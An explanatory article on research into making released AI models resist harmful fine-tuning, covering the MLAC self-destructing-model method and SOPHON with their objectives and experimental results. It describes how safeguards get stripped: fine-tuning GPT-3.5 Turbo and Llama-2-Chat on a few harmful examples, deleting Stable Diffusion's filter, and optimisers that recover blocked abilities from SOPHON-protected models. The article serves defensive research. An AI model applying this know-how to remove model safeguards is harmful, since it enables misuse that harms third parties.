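# Self-destructing models (MLAC) and SOPHON: training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

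## Why released models are hard to protect from harmful fine-tuning

Whoever publishes a model loses control over what other people train it to do next. Self-destructing models and SOPHON are two early attempts to address this AI safety problem. Both methods alter the model before publication so that further training for one chosen harmful use works poorly, while the model still does its intended job. Researchers at Stanford University first presented their algorithm for self-destructing models, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), in 2022 and published it in 2023. They tested it on a very small language model. A group from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group introduced SOPHON in 2024 for models that classify or generate images.

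A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the model's error on some examples (the loss) and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. A pre-trained model has been trained this way on broad data, such as text from across the web. Other people can then adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning, which continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples for that task. A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights and change them, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1.

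Fine-tuning a model can cost far less than developing one. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), a paper on a harmless subject, researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, with eight billion parameters, on 270 question-and-answer pairs in about 42 seconds on one graphics processor. This cost about two US cents, excluding the cost of producing the examples.

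Much of the saving comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 128 GB of memory. With LoRA, individuals can fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB consumer card. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA, with a few details set correctly, matches the quality of full fine-tuning on datasets of typical size.

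Fine-tuning works regardless of what the examples contain, so the procedure that adapts a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking will also adapt it to phishing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

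### What the existing protections leave open

In *Self-Destructing Models*, the paper that introduced MLAC, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reviewed the protections then in use and looked for where each one fails once someone has a copy of the weights. Their survey was hardly neutral, since they were arguing for a new method, but later events have mostly supported it.

In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment. These export controls can hinder anyone who wants to pre-train a large model, but they do much less against someone who already has the weights. Henderson and colleagues pointed to an open-source project that ran multi-billion-parameter Llama models on a MacBook Pro. Export controls on software were too narrow. A 2020 US rule covered programs for analysing satellite imagery only if they met four criteria, one of which was having a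 graphical interface. Meanwhile, a public demonstration showed how to adapt CLIP, a general-purpose image-and-text model, to satellite pictures using only open-source software.

US policy since then has not closed that gap. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the Commerce Department, issued a rule that controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes, exempted open-weight ones. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, still targets hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as covering remote access to advanced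 chips, along with chip design and manufacture. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints, but accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

A developer can limit access to a model in two ways. It can give the weights only to applicants who sign an agreement, as Meta did with the first Llama, but those weights soon turned up on BitTorrent. Or it can keep the weights and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). An API prevents copying and lets the developer cut users off, but it takes money and constant monitoring. It also requires every developer of a comparable model to do the same, because a malicious user refused by one can get an equally capable open model from another.

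Licences such as OpenRAIL forbid specific uses, including defamation and disinformation, but they rely mainly on people choosing to comply. To act against a violator, the developer has to find them and be able to afford a legal case, and the violator has to live somewhere that would enforce the ruling.

Output filters sit outside the model and scan what it produces. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with one that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code, and a Reddit user posted a tutorial claiming to show how to do it in five seconds.

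The remaining defense is safety training, which changes the weights themselves, usually by rewarding the model for answers that human raters prefer. Henderson and colleagues identified two ways around it, clever prompts and fine-tuning. Their example of fine-tuning is GPT-J, an open model that someone fine-tuned on posts from the forum 4chan and deployed there. The example is imperfect because GPT-J was a plain pre-trained model with no safety training. Better evidence came within months. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes how researchers overrode many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service. Overriding the safeguards in Llama-2-Chat, whose weights were public, took similar effort. A closed model with a fine-tuning service therefore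 carries a risk closer to that of an open model than the word "closed" suggests.

Each of these protections makes an attacker's work somewhat harder, and Henderson and colleagues did not dismiss them. They objected that nearly all of them try to keep the weights away from bad actors or to steer the model's behaviour during use, and that nothing made retraining harder once bad actors had the weights.

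### The threat model

After the Llama leak, Henderson and colleagues thought a defender should assume that the weights will eventually reach everyone. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe how this puts the defender at a disadvantage. The defender acts once, before release. The adversary then has the weights and chooses the training data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the number of updates. The defender cannot compensate by training for longer, because the adversary decides how much to train after seeing what the defender has done. No one can recall the weights once they are published. Partly for this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deliberate retraining for harm among the things to test before release.

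An adversary needs a model that gives harmful answers and still writes coherently. A defence can therefore succeed either by preventing the harmful learning or by making that learning destroy the model's coherence.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, list the conditions a defence should meet. The model must resist harmful training and remain about as good as before at harmless tasks. Its resistance must extend to harmful examples the defender never saw, since attackers are unlikely to share their data. Ideally, honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, or they too would have a reason to break the defence. To meet these conditions, the defender has to name the harmful task in advance and have data that approximates it, a requirement that Henderson and colleagues make explicit.

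Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make this onerous. On that view, a defence should be measured by how much effort it takes to undo.

### Training from scratch as the yardstick

An adversary can always discard the released weights, randomly initialise the same architecture and train it on the harmful task. Changing the released weights can't prevent this, so the most such a defence can do is make them no more useful to the adversary than random ones. Henderson and colleagues therefore made this their target. Task blocking means training a model so that adapting it to the blocked task (the use the defender wants to prevent) takes about as much effort as training from random weights. The resulting model is called a self-destructing model, which is a slight exaggeration because no part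 of it erases itself or switches off.

Training "from scratch" can mean two very different amounts of work. In the Stanford paper, it means training a randomly initialised model on examples of the blocked task, without repeating the pre-training. This takes little compute if the task is simple classification. Rosati and colleagues include pre-training when they assume that an attacker cannot afford to train a language model from scratch. A random network trained only on a few thousand harmful answers would barely learn to form sentences, so reducing a large language model to that level would be a far more drastic result than reducing a small classifier to the level of a randomly initialised one.

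Henderson and colleagues object to access limits because attackers can turn to another open model of equal ability, but the same objection applies to their own proposal. If a comparable unprotected model is available, the adversary's real alternative is that model, not the randomly initialized one used as the yardstick. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a related defence, similarly concedes that well-funded attackers could train or repurpose a separate harmful model, which would make protecting the released one matter less.

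Henderson and colleagues defined two measures of the head start. The first is for an adversary who is short of data:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the pre-trained weights and θʳ for random ones, Dₙ is a set of n examples of the blocked task, and M is a score such as accuracy. The set F holds the fine-tuning procedures that the adversary can try, which differ in learning rate, batch size and other settings. Its size roughly reflects the adversary's resources. The formula gives the best performance anyone can get from the pre-trained model minus the best they can get from a random one, using the same n examples and the same amount of searching. Averaging over several values of n gives an overall figure.

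Suppose that with 100 examples the pre-trained model reaches at most 80% accuracy and the random model at most 62%. The pre-trained weights then give the adversary an advantage of 18 percentage points. If the defender blocks the task and the adversary's best attempt reaches only 61%, the advantage becomes 61 − 62 = −1. Henderson and colleagues treat any value at or below zero as ideal, but going below zero helps the defender very little, since an adversary who notices can start from random weights and reach 62% again. The measured advantage also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches, because a tester who tries too few learning rates on the blocked model will record a success that a more thorough adversary could overturn.

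With plentiful data the random model may catch up in accuracy by itself, and what pre-training saves is time. The second measure covers that case by fixing a level of performance p and comparing the cost of reaching it:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta)=C(\mathcal{F},\theta^{r},p)-C(\mathcal{F},\theta,p)$$

C can be the number of arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or settings tried. If a random model took 5,000 steps to reach 90% and the pre-trained one took 400 (these figures are also invented), the saving would be 4,600 steps. With a perfectly blocked model, it would be zero. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure but did not use it, and left the study of compute to later work.

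That is a sizeable omission, because later research on language models often states resistance in training steps. Rosati and colleagues call resistance strong if harmfulness never crosses a set threshold, however long the attacker trains, and weak if crossing it takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. But Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they think it unclear whether finding suitable data would delay an attacker much either.

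### MAML and its reversal

Both measures depend on how the model performs after someone else has trained it, but the defender can only set the weights beforehand. Meta-learning offers a way to choose those weights based on how the model performs after further training. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in very few steps. Finn later co-wrote the self-destructing models paper.

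It does this with two nested procedures, which *How to train your MAML* (2018) calls the inner-loop and outer-loop update processes. The inner loop takes a copy of the current starting weights θ and fine-tunes it on a sample task i, with a handful of examples and perhaps a single gradient step of size α:

$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop checks how well the adapted copies do on fresh examples from their tasks. It then changes the original starting weights, with step size β, so that the copies would have done better:

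$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

This second formula computes the loss at the adapted weights θ′ but updates θ. The update requires differentiating through the inner step, which means taking a gradient of a gradient and adds computation. Finn and colleagues found that dropping the second-derivative terms made the network computation about a third faster and only slightly reduced accuracy, from 48.70% to 48.07% on an image test with one example per class.

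The simplest MAML experiment used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the model had to reconstruct the curve from a few points. After MAML training, it could do so from five points, even in a half of the range that contained none of them. A network trained on all the waves together failed because the same input had different correct outputs in different tasks.

Task blocking keeps both loops but reverses the aim for one task. The inner loop simulates an attack, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked copy does badly on that task. A separate term preserves the retained task, the use that must keep working. Extra training steps affect the two aims differently. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave model to perform well after one step, and it kept improving with more steps, as expected when every step pushes in the desired direction.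 The defender trains against a short simulated attack, but the resistance must survive a real attack that may be far longer, with every step pushing against it.

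## How MLAC trains a self-destructing model, and what its test showed

Henderson and colleagues at Stanford first presented MLAC as a poster at a 2022 workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They posted a preprint that November and published a longer version in August 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, where it received an honourable mention for best student paper. The longer version added the survey of export controls, licences and filters but kept essentially the same algorithm and experiment.

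### One round of training

MLAC treats a model as a body with interchangeable heads. The body holds nearly all the weights and turns a text into a list of numbers called its representation. A head is a small final layer that turns those numbers into an answer, such as "nurse" or "female". The defender trains one head for the retained task and another for the blocked task, which requires labelled examples of both. An adversary cares mainly about the body, since anyone can attach a new head.

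Each round of training has five steps:

1. Pick a fine-tuning procedure from a set that approximates what a real adversary might try. The experiment used a narrow set, such as K steps of Adam (a common optimiser) at a near-optimal learning rate.
2. Draw one batch of examples of the retained task, K batches of the blocked task for the simulated attack, and a further batch of the blocked task for scoring the attack.
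3. Copy the body, attach the blocked-task head and fine-tune both for K steps. This is the inner loop.
4. After each of the K steps, measure the copy's loss on the scoring batch. Also measure the original model's loss on the retained task.
5. Update the original body, the retained-task head and the settings of the simulated attack. This is the outer loop.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that is certain and right scores 0. One that gives each of two answers a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives the correct answer only a 5% chance scores 3.0. The update to the body is

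$$\tilde\theta\leftarrow\tilde\theta-\eta\nabla_{\theta}\Big(\ell^{d}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{h}_{k}\Big)$$

where θ̃ stands for the weights that the defender will release, η is the step size, ℓᵈ is the loss on the retained task, and ℓʰₖ is the loss on the blocked task after k steps of simulated fine-tuning. Making the bracket smaller means doing better on the retained task, or leaving the attacked copy worse at the blocked one. As in MAML, the gradient runs back through the fine-tuning steps to the starting weights. Because the formula averages over all K steps, an attack that makes quick early progress counts against the weights even if it later stalls.

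Suppose K is 4 and the retained-task loss is 0.50 (all figures in this example are invented). The blocked-task losses after the four steps of the simulated attack are 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.42, which average 0.55, so the bracket equals 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05. Now suppose a small change to the starting weights would raise the retained-task loss to 0.52 and the blocked-task losses to 0.69, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.60, which average 0.65. Because the average blocked-task loss would rise by 0.10 and the retained-task loss by only 0.02, the bracket would fall to −0.13, so the update moves the weights in that direction.

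The defender adjusts the blocked-task head's starting weights and the simulated attack's learning rate in the opposite direction, to *lower* the average blocked-task loss. This makes the next simulated attack stronger. If the learning rate were fixed, the defender might find weights that resist attacks only at that rate.

MLAC training takes a lot of compute. The experiment ran for 50,000 rounds with 16 simulated fine-tuning steps in each, or 800,000 steps in total, and the software had to differentiate through every step. Henderson and colleagues chose a very small model to save compute.

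### Adversarial censoring and the flipped-label problem

The "adversarial censoring" in MLAC's name comes from an older technique. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted to predict things like whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year without the predictions depending on a sensitive attribute such as gender. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the main network's representation, and trained the main network to prevent this while keeping its own predictions accurate. They acknowledged that alternating updates between the two networks is unstable, because the main network gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor.

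MLAC reduces to adversarial censoring when K is zero and the defender skips the calibration step described below. The defender measures how well the current head predicts the attribute with the current weights, without first fine-tuning a copy of the model, and trains the model to make those predictions worse. This hides the attribute from one classifier at one moment, which is a much weaker property than resisting retraining.

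Evidence of the weakness predates MLAC. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. The accuracy of an adversary trained to predict race from the network's representations fell to 49.0%, no better than chance. But when they trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the finished representations, it reached 56.0%, or 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries hid somewhat more of the demographic information, but never all of it. Someone with a model's weights has an advantage over these classifiers, because they can also retrain the network that produces the representations.

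A further problem with raising the loss on a two-way question is that the loss is highest when the model is confidently wrong. A model that labels 95% of women as men and 95% of men as women has learned the distinction very well, and an adversary only needs to swap its labels to get mostly correct answers. The defender would see a loss of 3.0 and record a success, while the swapped answers would have a loss of 0.05.

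To prevent this, MLAC corrects the attacked copy's answers before scoring them, a step that Henderson and colleagues call calibration or head adjustment. After each simulated step k, it finds the small matrix W that makes the correct labels as probable as possible:

$$W_k=\underset{-1\le W\le 1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_i y_i^{\top}\log\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,m_k(x_i)\big)$$

Here mₖ(xᵢ) is the pair of raw scores that the attacked copy gives to the two answers for example i, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and yᵢ marks the correct answer. Before the defender measures the loss, W can mix or swap the two scores, which corrects a model that reliably picks the wrong answer. The solver is differentiable, so the outer loop's gradient can pass through this correction.

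Calibration also limits how much the defender can gain. Setting every entry of W to zero gives both answers a 50% chance, so the corrected loss on a two-way question can never exceed 0.69. The defender therefore does best by reducing the copy to chance, and gains nothing more by making it wrong. Without calibration, the subtracted term has no upper limit. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), this made a version of MLAC for large language models diverge during training until the researchers capped the loss.

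### The test on biographies

The model was BERT-tiny, a small version of Google's BERT language model. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as having two layers and 4.4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the standard BERT-base.

The data came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations to study gender bias in automated hiring. Each biography is labelled with the person's occupation and a binary gender that the researchers inferred from the text. Henderson and colleagues kept the task of identifying occupation and blocked the task of identifying gender. They presented this mainly as a demonstration, but noted that a government could use similar software to identify members of a religious or sexual minority.

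A randomly initialised model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples of the original text, presumably by reading the pronouns, so pre-training gave an adversary almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Gender is still detectable without such cues, but harder to detect. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and gendered pronouns and trained a neural network on 42,000 biographies, it still identified gender 68.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It relied on words such as "husband" and "mother".

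The two tasks also overlap, which makes the defender's job harder than it would be with unrelated tasks. Almost every occupation in the data has more people of one gender than the other (women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion), so a model that recognises occupations well also holds some information about gender.

After 50,000 rounds of MLAC training, the researchers tested the model by acting as the adversary. They ran 50 fine-tuning trials with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies, using software that chose the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze based on the results of earlier trials. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and different examples. They compared the model with a randomly initialised model, ordinary BERT-tiny, BERT-tiny fine-tuned on occupations, and a model protected by adversarial censoring.

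The MLAC test also let the adversary choose its settings using the same large evaluation set that produced the final scores. The paper described this as heavily favouring the adversary, and it does raise the accuracy an attack can reach. But the comparison requires the same search for the random model, so using that set probably raised both scores and affected the gap between them less.

After fine-tuning, the model trained with MLAC identified gender almost exactly as well as the randomly initialised one at every dataset size. Its few-shot advantage, as the researchers defined it, was close to zero. Adversarial censoring had no visible effect once the adversary fine-tuned the model.

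The most informative comparison varied the number of simulated steps, K, between 0, 4 and 16. With 16 steps, the result came close to the random model's, even though the adversary could fine-tune for up to 1,000. The main doubt about training against a short attack was whether the resistance would hold against a longer one, and here it held for about 60 times as many steps as were simulated. However, the adversary had no more than 200 examples, so many of its steps would have reused the same biographies. A thousand steps on fresh data would be a harder test. Calibration mattered much less, improving blocking only modestly when averaged over the three values of K.

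Henderson and colleagues concluded that meta-learning was "genuinely necessary" to impede the harmful task. That is a fair reading of their comparison, but later evidence is more mixed. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues tested a related method on three language models with 14 million to about a billion parameters, removing its components one at a time. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, leaving out the simulated attacker clearly weakened the protection. When they instead measured the loss after retraining, the simulated attacker tended to help, but not in every setup.

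They also offered a hypothesis about why fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task helps. Ordinary unlearning may only make the relevant circuits dormant, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, cannot locate dormant circuits to erase them. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates the circuits, so the defender's gradients can reach them. If this is right, it would also explain why adversarial censoring failed on the biographies, since with K at zero the circuits are never reactivated.

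### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one pair of tasks and one very small model, and the defender and the adversary drew their examples from the same collection of biographies. A real adversary would use different data, perhaps longer texts or texts in another style. Henderson and colleagues listed this as future work, along with larger models and other ways of adapting a model, such as adapter layers, which add a few new weights to the network and train those. Because they did not measure how much compute an adversary would need, the result also doesn't show how the method would fare against an adversary with thousands of labelled biographies.

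An adversary could also attack MLAC by resetting some of the weights to random values. The researchers pictured MLAC as moving the weights to a point from which gradient descent easily reaches a good solution for the retained task but tends to get stuck on the blocked one. They accepted that a partial reset could get the adversary unstuck, but replied that it destroys part of the expensive pre-training, so the attack still requires more resources. The increase depends on how much of the network the adversary must reset, and is small if one layer is enough.

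The evidence on the retained task is weak because the comparison favoured MLAC. After fine-tuning on a few occupation examples, the MLAC model did better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but it had already trained on occupations for 50,000 rounds. The researchers acknowledged this advantage and claimed only to have shown that a model can be blocked on one task and still learn the other. The occupation loss is the only term in MLAC's objective that preserves the model's useful abilities, so a third task, such as sorting customer complaints, has no direct protection. Henderson and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a blocked model stays adaptable in general. For now, their result is better described as protecting a profession classifier than as protecting a general-purpose model.

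MLAC requires developers to name the harmful use in advance and collect data for it, which was easy for identifying gender in biographies. To block work on neurotoxins, one of the paper's examples of misuse, a developer would have to assemble a dataset about neurotoxins. The researchers acknowledged that such datasets carry their own risks and may harm the people who label them. They compared the work to red-teaming, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The comparison justifies collecting the data, but developers still can't collect data for harms that nobody foresaw.

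Henderson and colleagues left the model's creator to decide what counts as harmful, but warned that this choice can encode the creator's biases and said it should draw on a range of perspectives. They pointed out that developers already make such judgements when they list forbidden uses in model licences.

Because of these limits, the researchers said task blocking should be one layer of defense among several. They warned against overconfidence in it and expected a back-and-forth as adversaries learned to overcome particular techniques. Writing for Stanford HAI in November 2023, Henderson described the experiment as a success "in a constrained setting" and said the research area was at a very early stage. The researchers hoped to combine the method with safety training, so that a model that refuses harmful requests would keep refusing for as long as possible while someone tried to retrain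 it. BERT-tiny only classifies text and cannot refuse requests, so testing that combination had to wait for larger models.

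## How SOPHON makes image models resist fine-tuning, and where it gives way

SOPHON grew out of research on commercial misuse. A company that sells an image classifier may want it to work only on the kind of pictures a customer has paid for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained classifiers to do well on one collection of images, the source domain, and badly on another, the target domain. They minimised

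$$L=L_S-\min(\beta,\ \alpha\cdot L_A\cdot L_{\text{dis}})$$

where L_S is the loss on the source domain, L_A is the loss on the target domain, and L_dis measures how differently the network represents the two. The constant α scales the subtracted product and β caps it, so that it can't swamp the source loss. In the most extreme result, a classifier trained on digits over varied backgrounds recognised only 11.7% of plain handwritten digits, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary one.

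Wang and colleagues foresaw that if training changed only the network's final layers, anyone with a few labelled target images could undo the change by fine-tuning. They added L_dis to change the deeper layers too, but did not test it against that attack. Their robustness tests used methods for removing watermarks (hidden marks that prove ownership). Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) point out in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* that those tests gave the attacker data from the source domain, and that most later work also ignored fine-tuning on the target.

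*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ran the missing test by fine-tuning a non-transferable classifier. Its accuracy on the blocked images rose from 10.3% to 84.4% after 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while an unprotected model reached 84.8%. SOPHON's own method is named after an alien supercomputer that sabotages Earth's science in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Its aim, which the paper calls non-fine-tunable learning, is essentially the same as task blocking.

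### Two alternating phases

SOPHON's objective has the same two parts as MLAC's:

$$\min_\theta\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\ \phi\sim\Phi}\,L\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_S}\,L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here f_θ is the model, D_A is data for the blocked task, and D_S is data for the retained task. The fine-tuning procedure φ is drawn from a set Φ, and μ weights the retained task.

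MLAC combines the two aims in a single update, while SOPHON alternates between them. In the first phase, fine-tuning suppression, the defender simulates an attack as in MLAC, but for 50 steps instead of at most 16. The defender then changes the original weights so that the attacked copy performs worse. In the second phase, normal training reinforcement, the defender repairs any damage by training the original weights on a batch of retained-task data. By default, this cycle repeats 800 times.

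MLAC learns an effective learning rate for its simulated attack. SOPHON instead draws one at random from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01, and a batch size from five values between 50 and 250. Its simulated adversary sometimes keeps the whole model and sometimes replaces the final layer with a randomly initialised one, but always uses the Adam optimiser.

The researchers avoided differentiating through all 50 steps by using the first-order shortcut from MAML, which computes the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original weights. They acknowledged that this may make the method less accurate. Even with the shortcut, three high-end graphics processors, each simulating one attack per cycle, would together run 120,000 fine-tuning steps.

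### Replacing the loss

The suppression phase has to make the model worse, and the obvious way is to raise the ordinary loss. For classifiers this is cross-entropy, the loss that MLAC also uses. Its gradient with respect to a class's raw score z is

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_i}=\hat y_i-y_i$$

where ŷ is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In normal training the correct class's probability rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and the weights settle. When the defender pushes the other way, the gradient grows. As the correct class's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the gradient on its score goes from 0.90 to 0.99 in size, and the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 with no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show five failed runs in which the loss jumped, diverged or stopped being a valid number.

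They replaced it with losses that the defender *minimises*, so that the gradient fades as the model gets worse. Inverse cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of one minus the correct class's probability:

$$L_{ICE}=-\log(1-\hat y_{\text{correct}})$$

Its gradient on the correct class's score equals that class's probability, so over the same fall it shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01.

The second replacement loss measures the divergence of the model's predicted probabilities from a uniform distribution, in which each of C classes gets probability 1/C. Its gradient with respect to each score is ŷᵢ − 1/C, which reaches zero when the predictions are uniform. The researchers saw no instability in more than 200 training runs with these two losses.

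The uniform loss needs only images from the blocked domain, while inverse cross-entropy also needs their labels. Deng and colleagues expected inverse cross-entropy to be more selective, but did not test this. Used with faces labelled by race, for example, it should block racial classification but leave the model able to learn other tasks on the same faces, whereas the uniform loss should block every task on those faces.

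Image generators need a different loss. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to a picture, so that it can remove the noise and eventually produce pictures from noise alone. Raising its usual error, the squared difference between predicted and actual noise, is unstable for the same reason as before. The "denial of service" loss instead trains the attacked copy to predict zero noise everywhere. The gradient of this loss fades as the predictions approach zero, and a model that removes no noise can't generate pictures.

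### Results after 20 epochs

The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million parameters. Deng and colleagues pre-trained it on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and then trained it to resist fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. They gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images to the defender and the other half to the adversary, so the adversary's images were new to the model but came from the same dataset.

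After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, or 5,000 updates, the protected model correctly classified between 10.4% and 15.2% of test images, depending on which layers the adversary trained and whether they reinitialised the last one. Guessing would give 10%. A CAFormer trained from random initialisation reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85% when the adversary trained all its layers.

Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. On a test set of 500 pictures, that is 19 errors instead of 2. The SOPHON paper did not test whether users could still fine-tune the protected model for a harmless third task.

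SOPHON repeated the test with four other network designs and found that larger models kept higher accuracy on ImageNette. It suggested that size makes it easier to preserve accuracy while resisting fine-tuning. But the larger models were also more accurate before protection, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points for all five designs.

For the generator, SOPHON trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a collection of images of everyday objects, and made it resist fine-tuning on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, the protected model's error on them had fallen from 0.990 to 0.705, while a model trained from scratch reached 0.479. The protected model's error was still falling when the test ended, so this experiment doesn't show where it would have stopped. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

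When the protected CAFormer was fine-tuned on house numbers, its accuracy stayed at exactly 19.6% from the first epoch to the last. On handwritten digits, it stayed at 11.3% for at least 15 epochs. These figures equal the share of 1s in each test set, so the model was probably answering "1" to every picture, which would mean that fine-tuning had barely begun to work.

### What longer attacks recovered

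Those results came from an adversary using the momentum optimiser. Other common optimisers did much better against the same CAFormer model, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies show:

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | Protected, 20 epochs | Protected, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
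| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

Deng and colleagues added the last 30 epochs because accuracy was still climbing. By their calculation, the protected model ended 10.1 to 13.4 points above training from scratch with Adadelta and Adam. They stressed that this took the adversary "10 times the effort", 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. That comparison makes SOPHON look more effective than it was, because a few epochs of training from scratch gave only around 60% accuracy, while the extra epochs produced a better classifier.

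Henderson and colleagues measure an adversary's head start by the best attack available, not the average one. Fine-tuning with Adadelta scored about 22 points higher from the unprotected weights than from random ones, and still about 13 points higher from the protected weights. SOPHON delayed the adversary considerably but removed less than half of the eventual advantage. That advantage mattered little in this case, though, because a VGG network, an older and smaller design, reached the same 78.8% from scratch in 20 epochs.

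With Adam, the protected model stayed at about 10% through the tenth epoch, or 2,500 updates. That is 50 times the length of the simulated attack, close to the factor of about 60 in the MLAC test. In both cases, training against a short attack made the model resist a much longer one, but Deng and colleagues continued fine-tuning long enough to see the resistance fail.

The choice of optimiser may matter because a network that gives the same answer to everything is likely to have very small gradients. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam enlarge the updates to weights whose gradients have been small, which could help the network escape this state. Momentum does not adjust updates this way, but a high learning rate may have a similar effect. At the highest rate tested, the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, so some runs must have recovered far more.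 The researchers considered this rate too high for fine-tuning because the unprotected model's results were almost as erratic, but an adversary can keep the best of several runs.

The reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, raised two concerns. They counted any accuracy above what training from scratch would give as a partial success for the attacker. They also found it unclear how the results would carry over to fine-tuning methods the researchers hadn't tried. Deng and colleagues had run only preliminary tests with LoRA, for example, although those were encouraging.

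SOPHON did worse in an independent test by Hong and colleagues, who applied it to a VGG network with CIFAR-10 and the similar STL-10 as the two domains. Fine-tuning all layers on a tenth of the training data raised accuracy on the blocked domain from 24.8% to 72.9%. Even before this attack, accuracy on the retained domain was only 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. However, they trained each protected model for at most 50 epochs and noted that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. The incomplete blocking before the attack suggests that they stopped too early, so the results may not reflect a fully trained defence.

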